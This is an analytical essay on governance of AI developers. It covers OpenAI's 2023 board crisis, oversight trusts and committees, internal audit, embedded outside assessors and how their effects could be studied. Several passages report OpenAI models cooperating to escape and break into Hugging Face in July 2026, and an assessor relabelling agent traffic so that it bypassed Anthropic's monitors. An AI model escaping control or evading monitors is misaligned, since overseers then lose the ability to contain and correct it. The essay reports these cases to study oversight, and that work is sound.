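### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

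On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they could not keep him out. Concern that he was releasing products too quickly seems to have been part of the reason for the dismissal. The board had complete legal control of the company, and investors, who had been warned in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", could not remove any of its members.

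Microsoft offered Altman a job, and within three days of his dismissal about 700 of the 770 employees had threatened to move there unless he returned and the board resigned. One executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. A director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four remaining directors gave up their seats.

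Independence from shareholders did not help the board much, because most of the company's value depended on employees who could quit. Many of them also owned part of the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed. The 2025 restructuring gave the safety committee clearer powers but did not make it harder for staff to leave.

The committee's veto would not necessarily fail in the same way. In 2023 the board removed a popular chief executive without naming a specific danger that staff could weigh against losing him. Delaying one model for a stated reason would probably provoke less anger. But if the delay threatened a stock market listing that was about to make employees rich, they might well react as they did in 2023.

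### Tallarita's case for public regulation

*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a December 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article by the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, drew on the episode to argue that company boards cannot replace public regulation of catastrophic risk.

Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, sets out the argument in steps. A company that firmly commits itself to giving up profit will find it harder to raise money than one that leaves the question open. If it raises the money anyway, a competitor can hire its staff and use what they know without the same restrictions. Microsoft could have acquired much of OpenAI this way without paying OpenAI's shareholders. The main protection corporate governance offers is the right to decide what to do with the company's assets when something unexpected happens, and that right is little use if the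 asset is an AI system nobody can control. Tallarita therefore wants governments to impose legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

The claim about raising money may still hold, even though investors have put enormous sums into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's charter lets directors put profit first if they choose, which is the kind of ambiguity that Tallarita expected investors to prefer. OpenAI used to cap investors' profits, and Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

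The claim about control is strongest for systems that are already running. A committee that halts a model before release does not have to switch it off after it has escaped. However, the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so a committee that could only veto releases would have acted too late.

Tallarita thinks better boards could help until governments act. As Board Agenda summarises his advice, independence from executives and investors is not enough, because it gives directors no reason to pursue the social goal. He suggests incentives tied to that goal and outside scrutiny of directors' decisions. He also wants more "cognitive distance" on boards, meaning a difference between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He suspects the board that dismissed Altman had too little of it because so many of its members were AI experts, and that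 the business people who replaced them may also have too little.

### Overseers who do too much

Tallarita worries that overseers will give in to the pursuit of profit. Fried and Reiter argue in an essay for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that overseers may also do too much. Overseers who choose their own successors answer to nobody, so they may hurt both investors and their own cause.

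Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's social mission. This worked quietly for two decades. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

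Fried and Reiter think something similar happened at OpenAI. The board acted partly out of concern for safety, but Altman stayed, and researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left to start competing companies.

There are only two cases, and it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. The researchers might have left OpenAI anyway, and some now run companies that may be more careful. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes. Still, the Ben & Jerry's case is a reason to be cautious about relying on formal protections. In December 2025 its new owner imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

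Charities have controlled other companies for decades without such fights. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, uses income from the company to support a school, so its interests generally match those of investors. A body meant to hold back profitable but dangerous products will find it harder to avoid conflict with investors.

### The case for these structures

Anthropic's defenders make modest claims for the trust. Benefit corporation law lets directors consider the public interest but gives the public no way to make them do so. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when its decisions have consequences far beyond the company. Morley and his co-authors call the trust "a kind of modest experiment". This argument does not rule out government regulation,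 so it is compatible with Tallarita's view that boards are useful for a while but cannot replace regulation.

The trust's designers also anticipated the problem that Fried and Reiter describe. They present the shareholders' power to amend the trust as a failsafe in case the trustees behave unreasonably. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and agree that it makes a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely. But the power also makes the trustees less independent of shareholders, and so less able to protect the public.

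Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was really at risk. Investors would have to recognise the danger, and even then they could have a financial reason to overrule the trustees, as in the example of the AI release. Fear of public criticism or government intervention might deter them.

OpenAI's defenders can point to a committee with a real veto, a strict rule on safety and two attorneys general who can enforce the mission. The Foundation says its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", which is a fair description of Christiano. These arrangements do more to address the worry that overseers will do too little than to protect investors from overseers who do too much.

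Neither structure deals with competition. If one company's overseers stop a profitable but dangerous project, Fried and Reiter expect companies without such overseers to take it up. The veto would prevent a disaster that only the first company was about to cause, but it would do little to prevent one that several companies could cause. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause work on dangerous models, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable model. Mowshowitz interprets its October filing to mean that Anthropic will not act alone to slow the development of the most advanced AI. These companies' overseers have no authority over competitors, so slowing down together would require an agreement between developers or a law.

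## Which findings carry over to overseers of AI developers

People who cite board research in support of independent overseers at AI developers are making an argument of roughly this form:

1. Independent directors reduced the risks that researchers measured.
2. They did so in particular ways, such as uncovering bad news that managers were hiding.
3. Independent overseers at AI developers can work in the same ways.
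4. Working in those ways also reduces catastrophic external risk.
5. So independent overseers will reduce the catastrophic external risk from AI developers.

There is reasonable evidence that independent directors reduced the risk of share-price crashes, but the evidence on injuries is contradictory. It is less certain how they reduced risks, because researchers know who sat on a board and what later happened to the company, but almost never what the directors said in between. Nobody has tested whether the same methods work at AI developers, or whether they would reduce the risk of catastrophes.

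If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that overseers reduce the risk could be higher, because they might do it in a way that no board study has examined, such as using a safety committee's veto over releases. If the argument fails, overseers may still reduce the risk, but board research is no longer a reason to think so.

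### A test from medicine

Doctors often have to rely on studies of patients unlike their own. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, explain how to handle this under GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. Reviewers compare the population, treatment, alternative and outcome they care about with those in the studies, and lower their rating if the effect is likely to differ. For boards and AI overseers, the comparison looks like this:

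| | Most board studies | Overseers of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Hundreds or thousands of listed companies | A few developers, most of them controlled by founders or a foundation |
| Intervention | Directors without ties to management replace directors who have them | Trustees, foundation directors or committee members, some of whom choose their own successors |
| Comparison | Boards without an independent majority | Usually boards that already have a majority of outside directors |
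| Outcome | Share-price falls, fraud, fines or injuries | Harm to outsiders too large for the company to pay for |

A mismatch matters only if it would change the result. *GRADE Leitlinien*, a German version of an earlier GRADE guideline, advises reviewers to ask whether biological or social factors differ enough to change the size of the effect substantially. AI developers write software, while many of the companies in board studies make machinery or chemicals, but this difference probably matters little. Who controls the votes matters more, because the 2003 listing rules exempted companies with a majority holder, so they are a poor guide to companies that their founders control.

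Studies of forced board changes estimate the effect of gaining an independent majority. At the large AI developers, the open question is usually whether to add something beyond that, such as trustees who do not answer to shareholders. Studies of ordinary independent directors can't measure how much difference those trustees would make.

Every outcome that board studies measure is at best a stand-in for catastrophe. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* treats indirectness as likely to be "very serious" when evidence uses stand-in outcomes and also comes from a population other than the one of interest. In GRADE, a very serious problem normally lowers the evidence rating by two of the four levels.

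*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* reproduces the standard wording for each level of certainty. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. At the lowest level, the effects are "very uncertain". Even if board studies deserved the top rating for their own subject, they would show only that independent overseers "may reduce" catastrophic risk from AI. Since the studies also contradict one another, "very uncertain" is the fairer description.

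That conclusion applies to board research as a whole, but some of the ways directors reduce risk depend much less than others on the type of company or harm.

### Bad news that managers hold back

The finding that carries over best is that independent directors may help bring hidden problems to light. A manager might hide a failed safety test for the same reasons as a failed product, and directors can discover either in much the same way, whether shareholders or outsiders would have borne the loss. So if crash risk fell at companies with independent directors because managers there hid less, the finding is relevant to AI even though the research measured only shareholders' losses.

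For board oversight to work, somebody has to know about the problem or be able to find it. The news has to reach the directors without passing through the managers it embarrasses, and the directors have to understand it. They also have to be willing to act, which, unlike the other conditions, depends on who bears the loss.

In the earlier example, shareholders should oppose the AI release only if the chance of disaster is above 4%, while society should oppose it if the chance is above 0.2%. If managers tell the board that the chance is 0.1%, and an outside reviewer then shows that it is 1%, directors who consider only shareholders' money will still approve the release, but directors who put the public first will now refuse it. Better information protects outsiders most when the people who receive it have a duty to protect them, as OpenAI's directors do on safety questions.

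The theory of hidden bad news also assumes that managers know the bad news. Managers at an AI developer may not know it, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. Overseers therefore need people who look for problems as well as people who report them.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team is one way to provide such people. It works inside the company but reports to the board instead of to senior executives. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, which may rest on a flawed method.

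At an AI developer, the auditors could start with the company's tests of its own models. The people who run these tests during training are often the people who build the model, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly. Auditors could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only appears to. Schuett suggests that they could also take reports from whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the engineer's boss wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could bring the case to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

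Auditors would slow down model releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an audit team would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing, and no method exists yet for auditing an AI developer.

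The evidence for internal audit has the same gap as the evidence for independent directors. The studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, not with less harm to outsiders. This gap matters less than it would for a mechanism that relied on shareholders' anger, because a good auditor can check safety tests as readily as invoices, provided the auditor knows what a good safety test looks like.

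In the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, an audit team could have given directors who doubted Sam Altman's candour a second source of information, but Schuett says it is hard to tell whether that would have changed anything.

### Outside assessors inside the company

In 2026 AI developers began to let outside assessors work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first such assessment, which the research non-profit METR carried out at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. These flaws were previously unknown, so even honest managers could not have reported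 them to the board.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

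The access turned out to be narrower than promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But an employee with something alarming to report may be afraid of OpenAI being notified.

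The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

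Overseers most need the findings to reach them, and on this point one of the agreements is better than the criticism suggests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the assessors, decides on their requests for extra access, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. But the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute about its conditions directly to the committee if executives don't resolve it. BP's directors had no such source when they relied on managers' figures about their refineries. The agreement's weakness is that OpenAI's managers still decide much of what Transluce may examine.

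Other arrangements do less for overseers. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal route to the board if the company had refused to fix a problem. In October METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report using only the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. Anthropic's chief executive had promised outside evaluators ongoing access by September, but METR had taken on this review before the company announced the new arrangements. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

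Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who can choose when to invite assessors may do so when they expect good news. They recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Serious problems would go first to a senior safety employee, then to an oversight body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, and in exceptional cases to the government. They add that the oversight body is useful only if it is independent enough and can compel the company to act. Anthropic's trustees would have to do this through the directors.

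### The next board seat

Economists also expect independent directors to monitor well because they want to be invited onto other boards. This mechanism carries over worst, because it works only if the people who fill those seats notice and care about a director's failures. At ordinary companies, those people ultimately answer to shareholders, who lose money when a director misses a fraud but may not when a director lets the company harm strangers. In the toxic-release study, a polluting record barely reduced a candidate's chance of a seat.

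Catastrophic risk makes this worse, because blocking a release nearly always looks like a mistake. If each of 100 releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a director who blocks them all will on average have stopped 99 harmless releases and one disastrous one, and nobody can tell afterwards which one was disastrous. In the earlier example, each blocked release also costs shareholders a gain of $20 billion. A director who approves a release can usually point to a profit and no disaster, so concern for reputation pushes directors towards approval.

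Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation choose their own successors, so they don't need shareholders' approval to keep those positions. They may still want investors' good opinion if they hope to join other boards. But someone like Paul Christiano, whose reputation depends partly on other safety researchers, might lose more by approving a dangerous model than by blocking a safe one. Concern for reputation can protect outsiders when the people judging an overseer care about outsiders' safety. There is a hint of this in the injury study, where gains were greater if the press paid more attention or long-term investors cared about employees. This is a reason to ask who judges an overseer, even when the overseer is independent.

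### Replacing the chief executive

Boards dominated by outside directors were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. This can protect the public only if the board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and a reason to do so before a disaster, and if the company can still function after the dismissal.

Overseers of AI developers have the legal power to intervene, though it means little where the chief executive can vote out the directors, as at Meta. A reason to intervene is harder to find. An ordinary board can see from falling profits that something is wrong, but a company heading for a catastrophe may be doing very well financially. Its overseers would have to act on a broken safety commitment, a concealed incident or a near miss, and persuade other people that it was serious enough to justify intervening.

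OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last in 2023, when most of the staff sided with him. A written finding from an auditor or outside assessor might have given employees something specific to weigh. The power to dismiss a chief executive therefore carries over only in part to overseers of AI developers, and it depends heavily on good information.

The threat of dismissal might still make a chief executive more careful, even if the board never acts on it. But a chief executive who expects the staff to threaten to resign over the dismissal has less to fear from the board.

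### Paying executives for safety

Independent boards could also reduce harm by tying executives' pay to safety. The two injury studies' findings conflict on whether they do. Boards that do have an obvious measure in the injuries companies count every year, but there is no equivalent measure for catastrophic AI risk.

The bonus would also have to be very large. Suppose the chief executive of the $500 billion developer owns shares in it worth $1 billion, or 0.2% of the company. The release would raise the value of those shares by $40 million, with a 1% chance of losing the whole $1 billion:

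$40 million − 0.01 × $1,000 million = $30 million

A $5 million bonus for waiting would not be enough. The board would have to offer more than $30 million, or pay the chief executive with less stock from the start.

A bonus for having few incidents could even be harmful, because the easiest way to earn it is to report fewer of them. A board would do better to base the bonus on things an outsider can check, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and how quickly it fixed the faults they revealed. Even then, executives might do the tests that count towards the bonus and neglect the rest. Safety pay could carry over to AI developers, but only after someone works out what to measure.

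### Is scepticism a general habit?

A defender of board research could reply that this analysis separates types of risk too sharply. Good directors ask the same questions about fraud and explosions, such as who checked a number, what would happen if it were wrong and why the bad news appears so late in a report. If independence makes directors more willing to ask these questions, it should help with any risk, including those nobody considered when choosing them.

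This argument has some merit, because a director needs no knowledge of AI to ask a good question like "Has anyone outside the team that built the model tested it?" The fall in injuries that Guo and Wang found would also make sense if directors appointed to protect investors had simply asked more questions about everything.

Directors' questions help only if someone can answer them, and BP's combined figures hid problems at individual refineries. An ordinary director would not have thought to ask Anthropic whether changing one setting could hide an agent from its monitors. METR described some of the flaws it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems.

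Even sceptical people stop asking questions once they are satisfied, and what satisfies them depends on what they are trying to protect. A director who wants to know whether a danger could hurt the company may be content to learn that nobody could trace the harm back to the company, but that answer should alarm someone responsible for the public. The habit of asking questions probably does carry over to overseers of AI developers, which is another reason to rate the information mechanism highly, but they can't use it to decide how much risk to accept.

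### A study that researchers could run

Researchers can't wait for catastrophes, but they could study what overseers do. Three outcomes would be practical to record:

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or changed | The share of planned releases that overseers stopped or attached conditions to, with the reasons they gave at the time | A company with safer models needs fewer delays |
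| Safety commitments kept | The share of the company's dated promises that an outside assessor finds it kept | A company can score well by promising little |
| Time to disclose incidents | Days from discovery until the company tells its overseers, the people affected and the public | A company that looks harder finds more complicated incidents |

These are also proxies, but they are closer to the overseers' job than a share price is. The researchers should fix the definitions in advance and, as far as possible, have each case judged by people who don't know which company it involves.

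Researchers would also need to know who made each decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. This pause would count as a delay, but it is evidence about overseers only if they were involved in it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) lists a series of decisions involved in the Hugging Face break-in, including how to supervise an untested model, what to do on discovering that models were cooperating to escape, and how soon to resume training. A study could record when the safety committee learned of each decision and whether it changed any of them.

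Some data already exist. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, has asked developers standard questions about outside testing, and OpenAI answered with the names of the organisations that examined its o3 model. But companies' own answers are not enough, because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate (Brundage, 2026). Embedded assessors could check those answers. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI safety law. These audits should provide comparable records for several companies.

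The simplest comparison is between companies with special overseers and companies without. Of the four large developers described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic have them, and Alphabet and Meta do not. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second on every outcome. There are six ways to pick two companies out of four, so even if overseers made no difference, chance would put these two on top one time in six, or about 17% of the time. With six companies, three of each kind, the figure would be one in 20, which just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Recording 500 incidents instead of 50 would not help, because there would still be only four companies.

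Whether a company has these overseers also depends on its founders. Founders who worry about catastrophe are more likely to set up a trust, and they would be more likely to delay a dangerous model even without one.

Following the same company over time removes some of these differences. Researchers could compare OpenAI's decisions before and after Christiano joined the safety committee in September 2026, using other developers to account for changes across the industry. But the break-in and the promise of outside assessors came at about the same time, and the models kept improving, so the researchers could not separate Christiano's influence from the effects of these other changes.

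A better design would randomize findings within a company. Assessors would send every finding to managers and immediately send the most serious ones to the safety committee as well. For each of the rest, a coin toss would decide whether the committee saw it at once or after 30 days. The researchers would compare how many faults in each group the company had fixed within those 30 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Assessors therefore already have a reason to record when they report each fault and when the company fixes it.

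If managers fixed 60% of the faults within 30 days on their own and 85% when the committee was watching, the number of findings needed in each group for 80% power would be:

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.60)² = 46.1, or 47 after rounding up

That makes 94 findings in all. METR found only several flaws in its three-week assessment at Anthropic, so the trial might need a year or more of continuous assessments, perhaps at more than one developer. Managers who knew about the trial might also hurry to fix everything, which would hide the effect.

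This trial would test whether sending bad news straight to overseers gets problems fixed faster. It would provide the first direct evidence on the mechanism that carries over best, but only from companies that volunteer and only for faults cheap enough to fix in a month. It would not show whether a committee would hold back a model worth $20 billion. Such large decisions are few, so researchers would have to study them one at a time, from minutes and interviews.
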